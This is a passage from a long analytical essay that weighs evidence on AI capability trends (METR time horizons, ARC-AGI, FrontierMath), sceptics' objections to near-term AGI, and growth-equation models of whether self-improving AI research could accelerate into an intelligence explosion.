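METR (2026) published the first four values in January, with a new set of 228 tasks. The Opus 4.6 value comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the Mythos value from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026). The first four predate a correction that METR (2026) reported in March. Fixing a modelling mistake lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 after the fix.

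In METR's January data, the horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17. But METR's older set of tasks had given a doubling time of 109 days for the period since 2024. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. The upward trend is therefore much more certain than its exact rate.

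The measurements become very weak at the top of the range. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. The best models now succeed on most of these tasks. If a model passes nearly every task, its curve doesn't fall to 50% anywhere in the data, and the horizon depends on how someone chooses to extend the curve. That is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Mythos to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

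The data were also sparse at shorter horizons. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models in 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's set had only 14 tasks in that range. The topics of those tasks were public, so a laboratory could have raised its score by training on those topics, perhaps unintentionally. A commenter replied that the evidence for exponential growth in horizons also includes six years of earlier results and similar trends in other data. This is a good defence of the overall trend, but not of any particular model's estimated horizon.

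In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new METR measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). On these figures, the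 slowdown had not started by November.

### Benchmarks that models solved quickly

Time horizons mostly concern programming. Other benchmarks test whether AI can cope with something new, and models have improved on them even faster.

The ARC-AGI benchmarks grew out of work by the AI researcher François Chollet, who thinks that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently and that already having many skills is not enough. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, the best public AI systems scored in single digits. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%.

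ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, while the best AI model at release scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation gave two scores for Astra, both dated 3 September. Each score used a different harness, the software that passes observations to a model, manages its memory and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, so the comparable rise over the six weeks from July was from about 30% to 62.7%. The 99.9% score shows what the model can do with better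 support.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the institute Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set with 43 problems in Tier 4. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra scored 97.6% on those 43 problems in September 2026 and then solved the last one that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated fourteen months after its launch.

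Some of the newest claims are about solving open mathematical problems rather than benchmark scores. In September OpenAI said that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous open questions in mathematics (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). In November the blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved another, the Riemann Hypothesis, and that Anthropic had cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. That is one blogger's account, and mathematicians need to confirm a result this important.

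### Why the trend might lead to AGI

The best reason to expect the trend to continue is that it has lasted through several changes of method. Horizons kept growing as developers first made models larger, then trained them to reason at length, then built agents that use tools. Critics who predict that growth will soon stop should explain why the obstacle they foresee is different from earlier ones.

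Supporters of the second assumption can point to evidence from several kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other domains, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential trends at very different levels, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. These differences matter because AGI has to match people on most cognitive tasks, not only the ones AI does best. If horizons grow tenfold a year everywhere, a field where the horizon is a hundred times shorter is only two years behind. If growth in that field is slower, the gap could last much longer.

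Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think that AI may automate AI research before most other work, because AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. They report that in 2023 the best systems could do research tasks that take an expert seconds, and that the best systems can now do tasks that take hours or days. If they are right, the second step of the argument, the move to superintelligence, could begin before anyone has built a fully general machine.

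### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called it the "first-step fallacy" to believe that any improvement in AI is progress along a single path to human-level intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. Climbing a tree does bring the monkey closer to the moon, but nobody will reach the moon by climbing higher trees.

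In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described four fallacies about AI. The first is that progress on narrow tasks is progress towards general intelligence. People had described IBM's chess program Deep Blue, its quiz program Watson and the language model GPT-3 as first steps towards much more general AI. Mitchell agreed with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus that the unexpected obstacle had always been common sense.

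Deep Blue, for example, was superhuman at chess, but its method of searching through millions of positions was of little use for writing a letter. Today's models fit this pattern less well because the same model writes letters, programs and proofs, and training on one kind of problem often helps with another. They have also become much better at the everyday questions that Dreyfus thought AI would be unable to answer.

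That weakens the analogy without refuting it, since a tall tree may have many branches. A curve that will later flatten can look exactly like an exponential until it does. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting an S-shaped curve to its data. Because the data show no sign of slowing so far, tiny differences in them would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The data therefore can't rule out a ceiling or show where one would be. Pointing out the fallacy is a good objection to someone who treats the trend as proof, but a critic who wants to conclude that AGI is far away needs to show something more, such as that AGI requires an ability present methods can't supply.

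### What the benchmarks leave out

Reliability is one candidate. A 50% success rate would be hopeless for an employee working without supervision, and the 80% horizon is always much shorter. METR replies that the two horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects higher levels of reliability to follow the same trend. If the curve keeps its shape with k equal to 1, a model that succeeds half the time on 40-hour tasks would need a 50% horizon of 792 hours to succeed 99% of the time on eight-hour tasks. That is between four and five doublings, which would take less than a year and a half at the November rate, so poor reliability would only delay AGI.

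The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the curve looks very different in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he used data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal research tasks to estimate that their AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark gave lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Some of this gap was expected, since METR's human times come from people who don't know the project, and an expert might be up to ten times faster. Naam's more serious finding is that the length of task that OpenAI's AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predicted.

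OpenAI's *Research acceleration* also reports fast progress on longer tasks. From March to October 2026, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight. Both findings can be true if agents are improving quickly at long tasks but still fail too many short ones. That would make the real curve flatter than the benchmark's, and high reliability could then be much further away than the calculation above implies. Results also depend heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

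The tests themselves probably cause part of this difference. METR needs tasks that start from a full written description and that a computer can mark, whereas a job usually involves other people, unclear goals and results that are hard to judge. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its employees considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests are especially relevant to the second assumption because developers have made much of their recent progress by training on problems with checkable answers, and a choice of research direction either can't be checked or can be checked only months later.

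Supporters can reply that models were also bad at checkable problems until developers found ways to train for them. They can reasonably expect judgment to improve in the same way, though Chan and colleagues leave open how widely training on fast, checkable feedback will generalise. So far, the evidence on judgment comes from a few recent tests rather than a long-term trend.

Continual learning is another gap. A person who joins a company gets better at the job over months, but a standard language model's weights are fixed once training ends, so it retains a lesson only if the lesson stays in its context or notes. Most benchmarks don't measure this difference because each task starts afresh. Developers can partly compensate with better external memory, and Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest this helps a lot over the course of a game. It is much less clear whether notes can replace months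 of experience.

Ord goes further and considers an infinite time horizon, which in the formula above means only a 100% chance of success at every task length, not infinite ability. The system would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the benchmark, but it could still lack continual learning, creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. Another system could still be far better at harder problems or use much less computing power. There is no good reply to this as a point about measurement, and METR itself says that long horizons on its tasks would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. A defender can only argue that the missing abilities will arrive along with the measured ones, or that AI research can do without them. METR's failed evaluation designs count against the second argument, since designing evaluations is part of AI research.

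### Language models and scaling

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, objects to the kind of system as well as the tests. Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) that he still calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He argues that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that machines should instead learn to predict, in more abstract terms, how the world behaves.

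He has also offered a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a small chance e of taking the answer irreparably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is (1 − e)^n. With e at 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays correct 37% of the time and one of 10,000 tokens almost never does. The argument depends on errors being irreparable, but current models check their work and go back to fix mistakes. Without that ability, they would have no chance at programming tasks that take a person days.

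The argument about the physical world has held up better, though developers now train models on images and video as well as text. LeCun concludes that AGI needs a different design. If he is right, the present trend would break and AGI might be delayed by years. He still expects machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually.

Many researchers have shared his doubt. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is good evidence that the assumption was controversial among experts. However, the question was about *current approaches* in early 2025, and developers have since changed their methods as well as the size of their models. A respondent could have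 answered "very unlikely" and still expected AGI within ten years by some other route. The survey also predates nearly all of the results described above, and we don't know how many of the 475 would give the same answer today.

### A proof that AGI is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) goes much further and claims to prove mathematically that nobody can build human-like AI in a practical amount of time by training it on data.

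In one thought experiment, an engineer can use any learning method, present or future, and draw as many perfect examples of situations paired with human behaviour as she likes. She has to find a program of limited length that behaves as a person might in a new situation, and it only has to do so slightly more often than chance. The requirement is deliberately weak, because if she can't meet it, she certainly can't build something that passes for human.

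The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a fast solution to one problem would also give a fast solution to another that experts already believe to be hard:

1. Suppose that the engineer has a fast method that always works.
2. Take a hard problem from complexity theory. Someone supplies samples of inputs and outputs, and promises that either a short program reproduces them perfectly or no short program beats chance. The task is to decide which.
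3. Give the samples to the engineer's method and test the resulting program on fresh samples. If it beats chance, the first answer is right, and otherwise the second is.
4. The method has now solved the hard problem quickly. It could therefore also solve every problem in the huge class known as NP, which almost all experts think is impossible. So there is no such method.

The proof depends on its third step, in which the engineer's method must work on whatever samples the hard problem supplies. Those samples can follow any pattern and need not resemble anything people do. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) identified this as the proof's unjustified assumption. The proof shows that no fast method can learn *every* possible pattern of behaviour, but human behaviour is only one pattern and may be much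 easier to learn than the worst case. Similarly, computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every possible timetabling problem, yet schools produce timetables every year.

Replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the names of animals in photographs" also exposes the gap. The reasoning stays the same, so the proof would show that machines can't learn to recognise animals even slightly better than chance, though they have done so for years.

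To repair the proof, its supporters would have to show that human behaviour has the structure that makes learning hard. Guerzhoy sees two barriers to this. They would need a precise mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has. They would also need to account for a learning system's inductive biases, the patterns it tends to find first, since these can make a problem easy for one system and hopeless for another. His reply leaves open whether human-level AI is feasible. And AGI, in the sense of matching skilled people at cognitive tasks, doesn't require a machine to behave like a person.

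### Sceptical predictions that failed

Sceptics have a poor record of predicting specific things that AI would not do. In a January 2022 podcast interview, LeCun gave the example that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He thought that no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Within about a year, language models were correctly predicting that the object would move. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician who is not generally sceptical about AI, saw some of the first FrontierMath problems in 2024 and expected them to resist AI for at least several years. Astra nearly completed the benchmark's hardest tier less than two years later. For years, the ARC-AGI puzzles seemed to show that AI could not work out unfamiliar rules, but that claim no longer holds in its simple form.

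The failure of earlier objections doesn't show that the remaining ones will fail. People remember spectacularly wrong predictions but rarely credit a sceptic who correctly said that some system was not close to AGI. Enthusiasts were also wrong to see Deep Blue and Watson as first steps towards AGI. Still, the sceptics' failed predictions are a good reason to be suspicious of the argument that AGI is far off because today's models can't do some particular task. Doubts about judgment, reliability in real work and learning on the job have survived longer, partly because they are harder to test.

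### Whether AGI has already arrived

In September 2026 some people claimed that AI had already reached AGI. Axios reported that after OpenAI released Astra, the company's leaders and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke openly of the arrival of AGI. OpenAI also said that Astra had saturated the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation replied that it was not claiming Astra was AGI, and The Next Web objected in a headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field's claims, also disputed that Astra was AGI.

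Whether AGI has arrived depends on the definition. If AGI only has to match a typical skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, there is a serious case that Astra qualifies, although nobody has given it the broad set of tests that would settle the matter. OpenAI's charter sets a higher standard, outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and the company's own data are evidence against its systems meeting it. In October its agents still failed more than half of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, in a field that suits AI unusually well. If AGI has to beat the best people at everything, the evaluations that METR's staff found useless are enough to rule out the models METR tested.

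By the loosest definition, AGI may already have arrived without any obvious explosion in AI progress, in which case reaching it isn't enough to cause one immediately. AI could also transform its own development long before it met the strictest definition. The next step of the argument therefore depends on how much a system speeds up the work of building a better one, whether or not it counts as AGI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines this speedup directly, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

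## How self-improving AI could accelerate

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to bring the next one sooner, so a single speed-up of AI research would not cause one. Researchers can write the conditions for an explosion as a short equation, but finding the numbers to put into it is much harder.

### A workforce of AI researchers

Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the workforce that does AI research, and that workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The workforce grows because a developer can run many copies of an AI system, and each copy may work faster than a person. The paper concentrates on software, meaning algorithms, data and training methods. A laboratory can use better software almost immediately, while a better chip has to be manufactured first.

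Older technologies have loops like this too. Engineers use computers to design faster computers, but people do much of the work, so a faster computer speeds up only part of the process. As AI takes over more of AI research, each improvement to AI speeds up a larger share of that research.

The paper estimates the size of the first automated workforce with one division. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 (ten trillion) tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day:

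10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers.

That is 20 million researchers. If the estimate of tokens per day of work is ten times too high or too low, the number could be anywhere from 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers.

This calculation assumes that AI already works at an expert's level and costs no more to run than today's models. It also measures output in tokens rather than finished research. If expert work required much longer reasoning, and so a hundred times as many tokens, the workforce would shrink to 200,000, which is well below the paper's range but still far more than any AI company employs.

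Better software would then let the same chips run more AI researchers. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the ability, though cheaper hardware explains part of the fall. At those rates, a fixed budget would pay for a hundred times as many AI researchers after between eight months and just over two years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

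### Why more researchers may not be enough

The main force working against the loop is that new ideas get harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured this by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. If ideas stayed equally easy to find, this ratio would stay the same, and a constant number of researchers could keep a technology growing by the same percentage every year.

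The ratio fell in almost every case they examined. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research on crop yields became about 5% less productive each year. Across the US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity was growing no faster.

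Chips therefore improved steadily only because the industry kept adding researchers. In the AI loop, progress itself adds researchers, and it accelerates if their number grows faster than the research gets harder.

### The growth equation

Most models of the loop adapt an equation that economists use for technological growth:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software. If new algorithms need only a third as much computing power to reach the same performance, A has tripled.
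- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- E is the effective amount of research labour.
- λ (lambda) sets how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the workforce doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.8, it makes progress only 1.7 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a constant workforce improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, it only adds the same fixed amount every year.

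Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the supply of chips stays the same. When software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. So E = kA, where k is a constant, and putting kA in place of E gives

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ = c × A^(1+λ−β),

where c is another constant, equal to k^λ. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

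growth rate = c × A^(λ−β).

Chan and colleagues express the returns to research effort as the ratio r = λ/β. When r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. When r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. When r is below 1, AI still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year.

Researchers can estimate the ratio from past growth because, while a technology improves at a steady percentage rate, r is the number of times its quality doubles for each doubling of research. In just over forty years, transistor density doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, doubled just over four times. That makes r about 5. The research group Forethought gives a similar figure for computing power per dollar in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). So r was far above 1 even in the best-known case of ideas getting harder to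 find. The figure for labour alone would be lower, because these estimates measure research by spending, which also pays for equipment.

Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, rather than the ratio λ/β. The difference is easy to miss because the threshold is 1 on both definitions, and the two are equal when β is 1. But when λ is 0.4 and β is 0.2, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is only 1.2. A value of r from one paper can therefore give wrong results in another paper's formula if the two papers define r differently.

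### A worked example

Chan and colleagues take their values from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an Epoch AI analysis. Averaging its central estimates for three fields of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39.

With these values, each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.40, or 2.64. It also makes new ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^1.01, or 2.01. The growth rate therefore rises by a factor of 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last.

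The paper sets the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to halve the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. The table shows how long later doublings take, and includes a second case in which only λ changes, to 0.8.

| Doubling of A | Months it takes (λ = 1.40) | Total months (λ = 1.40) | Months it takes (λ = 0.8) | Total months (λ = 0.8) |
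| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 6.0 | 15.7 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 8.1 | 30.7 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 10.8 | 50.8 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 14.4 | 77.7 |

In the first case, the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings, which take about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

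If the doublings kept shortening in the same way, they would take no more than 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.763), or about 19 months, in total. By then, A would have doubled infinitely many times and reached infinity. The twentieth doubling would take about 19 hours. No real research programme could do this, so the equation must stop describing reality before then. Chan and colleagues accept this, since some problems have to be solved in order and hardware can run only so fast. The equation may still describe the first few doublings well, but it can't be used to predict when it will fail.

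Suppose the only change is to set λ, the measure of how much a larger workforce helps, to 0.8. Then r is about 0.79, and each doubling takes about 16% longer than the last. After 17 months, A has risen about ninefold instead of several hundredfold. The ninth doubling comes after nearly six and a half years, and A never reaches infinity.

The value of 0.8 is closer to standard theory than 1.40. Ord explains that Charles Jones, the economist whose theory the equation comes from, sets λ at no more than 1 because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. With a λ of 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill admit in a footnote that this is unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately, but hope the ratio between them is more reliable.

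If the estimate of the ratio r is right, a lower λ should come with a lower β. If λ is 0.8 and r is still 1.39, then β is about 0.58, each doubling takes about 14% less time than the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes roughly 28 months. So an unrealistic λ mainly undermines the 17-month figure. Whether progress accelerates at all depends on the evidence for r.

### How good the estimates of r are

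Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, and the result by an average rate of improvement in software efficiency. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models, but the 90% intervals are very wide. The interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include values below 1.

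These intervals leave out several sources of error. One is that the number of papers on language models is a poor measure of the research that improved them, because ideas cross between fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to work on computer vision. Excluding computer vision papers therefore misses some relevant research, but including them all would add a great deal of irrelevant work.

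Ho and Whitfill therefore tried another measure, combining OpenAI's staff numbers with its spending on computing power. They estimated that from 2022 to 2025 its staff grew at a continuous rate of 0.85 a year and its computing power at 1.3. (A rate of 0.69 would mean doubling every year.) Software efficiency grew at 1.1. If computing power counts for two thirds of research effort and staff for the rest, effort grew at about 1.15, which makes r about 0.96. Among other gaps, this method leaves out research that OpenAI borrowed from universities, and including it would raise r if academic research grew more slowly. Still, a reasonable change of method moved r from well above 1 to slightly below it.

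A more general problem is that AI companies rapidly increased their use of computing power throughout the years that the estimates cover. Chan and colleagues point out that some software advances are only useful at large scale. The transformer, for example, helps much more when developers train it with a lot of computing power. Some of the progress that the estimates credit to research may therefore have come from more computing power, and r would then be lower when computing power grew slowly. This is a serious weakness because the loop in the equation is supposed to work with a fixed supply of chips.

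Correcting other omissions would raise r. Most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as further training or better tools. They also treat a more capable system as equivalent to more researchers. But a million mediocre researchers might never have an idea that one brilliant researcher would have. If so, a gain in ability is worth more than the equation allows.

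This last problem also concerns what A measures. E = kA is exact if A is the efficiency of *running* AI, because the same chips can then run proportionally more copies. But the available estimates measure the efficiency of *training*, and more efficient training leads to more capable systems rather than more copies. The equation still holds if doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, but Chan and colleagues call that assumption potentially questionable.

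Forethought's central estimate of r for software is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and it puts the chance that the software loop would accelerate at about 50%. Its analysis adjusts earlier Epoch estimates by judgment, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Still, about 50% seems a fair reading of the evidence on diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues are somewhat more confident, but they note that their conclusion relies on limited data and simplified models. Neither number accounts for shortages of computing power and data or for tasks that AI can't do, any of which could prevent acceleration even if r is above 1.

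Finally, economists developed this equation for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, but an AI company might go from a few thousand researchers to several million. If its workforce grew a thousandfold overnight, a λ of 1.40 would shorten the first doubling from 4.5 months to about 12 minutes. Even a λ of 0.8 would shorten it to about 13 hours. The worked example doesn't produce this result because it starts at today's pace, as if full automation brought no sudden increase in the workforce.

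That makes the example cautious in one respect, but it also shows that the equation can't be right for very large workforces. Ho and Whitfill explain that the equation sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, even though experiments take time and some discoveries have to wait for others. They mention an alternative by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the current quality of software limits how much adding researchers can help, but it is harder to fit to data.

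### The time each round takes

In the growth equation, improvement is continuous, so each small gain immediately helps produce the next. In practice, a laboratory designs and trains a system before using it to help design another. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it matters more than the growth equation implies.

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) gave an early model of the loop. The price of computing power had been halving about every four years. Solomonoff argued that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the research community would be twice as large and the price would halve in two years instead. Cheaper computers would then allow more artificial scientists, who would make computers cheaper still. In his equations, the size of the community reached infinity after 4.6 years if the first year's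 spending bought the equivalent of the whole human community. With a hundredth of that spending, it took 21.5 years.

Ord's simpler version of this model begins with computers that double in speed after two years. AI researchers running on them then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

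so infinitely many doublings take place within four years. Ord calls growth of this kind, which reaches infinity at a finite date, singular growth. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do this. Solomonoff warned that such infinities usually mean the equations are breaking down, and predicted only that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold.

In this example, the generation time shrinks towards zero. Ord proves that this is essential. When improvement comes in separate rounds, growth is singular only if both of these conditions hold:

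- The generation times of all the rounds, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to more than any finite amount.

Each round adds a finite amount, so A can reach infinity by some date only if infinitely many rounds finish before then, which is the first condition. The second condition is necessary because infinitely many gains can add up to a finite total, as the times do in Solomonoff's example. If both conditions hold, A passes every finite level before that date.

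The generation time must also shrink fast enough. If the second round takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long, and so on, the times approach zero but their total grows without limit, so there is no singular growth, however large the gain in each round. Halving the time every round is more than fast enough, and even a small fixed gain per round then produces singular growth. Ord concludes that singular growth depends much more on shortening the rounds than on increasing the gain from each one.

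A fixed minimum time per round therefore rules out computers becoming infinitely fast in a finite time. Suppose that no round in Ord's version of Solomonoff's example can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. After four years, computers are 64 times as fast instead of infinitely fast. But they then become about 4,000 times as fast each year by doubling in speed every month, which is still far faster than any progress people have experienced.

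Forethought estimates that training a new leading model currently takes about three months, although smaller improvements to an existing model take much less. Suppose the first worked example moves in three-month rounds, with the speed of research in each round set by the AI available at its start. After 18 months, A has risen about 18-fold, compared with about 1,900-fold under the continuous equation. The tenfold speed-up takes about 27 months instead of 17. The gains still grow with each round, and the tenth alone makes A about five times as large.

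Developers could shorten each round of self-improvement. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests that AI could make its own training faster, so that each generation would take less time than the one before. Ord, who discusses this suggestion, expects the time per generation to stop falling at some minimum. The fastest loops, such as rewriting the software around a model, can take seconds, but they change only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of improvements unless the model itself got better.

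Hardware loops are slower still. Forethought estimates that it takes many months to bring a new chip design into production and years to build a chip factory. But it considers these loops more likely to accelerate than software alone. Setting aside human obstacles such as regulation, it gives a 75% chance of acceleration if AI improves both software and chip technology, and 90% if AI and robots also make the chips. If those figures are right, a failure of the software loop might only delay acceleration until AI could also do the hardware work.

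### The phases of an explosion

If the generation time has a minimum, an explosion may go through several kinds of growth. Ord thinks it quite plausible that each round improves AI by about the same percentage. He then expects four phases, which he numbers from 0:

- In phase 0, people do all the research and AI improves exponentially, by a steady percentage each year.
- In phase 1, AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls towards machine speed. The percentage growth rate rises throughout this phase, so growth is faster than exponential.
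- In phase 2, AI does all the research and the generation time is close to its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than in phase 0.
- In phase 3, AI approaches some upper limit on its abilities, and growth slows until it stops.

In this account, acceleration happens only in phase 1. The worked example starts at full automation and accelerates from there, but Ord expects acceleration to end soon after full automation unless the rounds can keep getting shorter or the percentage gain per round increases. The two accounts can match on the early months and still differ widely on how fast AI progress eventually becomes.

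The change from phase 0 to phase 1 would be hard to recognise. A rising growth rate doesn't show that growth is singular. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the pattern could continue forever without the measure reaching infinity. Chalmers admitted that the choice of scale matters too. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Ord therefore recommends that laboratories measure their generation times and suggests that governments could require them to report the figures. How far and how quickly those times can fall is better evidence about an explosion than a few months of growth rates.

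Ord is not reassured by how hard singular growth is to achieve. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed never rose again, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

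## Reasons to doubt the acceleration and what has been measured

Thorstad thinks AI is unlikely to accelerate in this way for long. He disputes only the assumptions about growth. For the sake of argument, he accepts that "general intelligence" is a clear idea and that machines will match people soon, though many critics deny one or both of these claims.

Thorstad begins by quoting a 2012 report, co-written by Eric Horvitz, in which a panel of the AAAI regretted a tendency to dwell on the "radical long-term outcomes of AI research". Horvitz has since co-written Chan and colleagues' paper, which urges governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. So the subject has become more respectable, but that doesn't answer Thorstad's objections.

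### What Thorstad rejects

Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and humanity's fate depends on them.

Growth can accelerate in absolute or relative terms. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 accelerates in absolute terms, because the second increase is larger than the first, but not in relative terms, because it doubles both times. Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense, and Thorstad points out that it can be far too slow for an explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would still take 20 years. Most defenders of an intelligence explosion therefore assume that each doubling takes less time than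 the last. In Bostrom's 2014 model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

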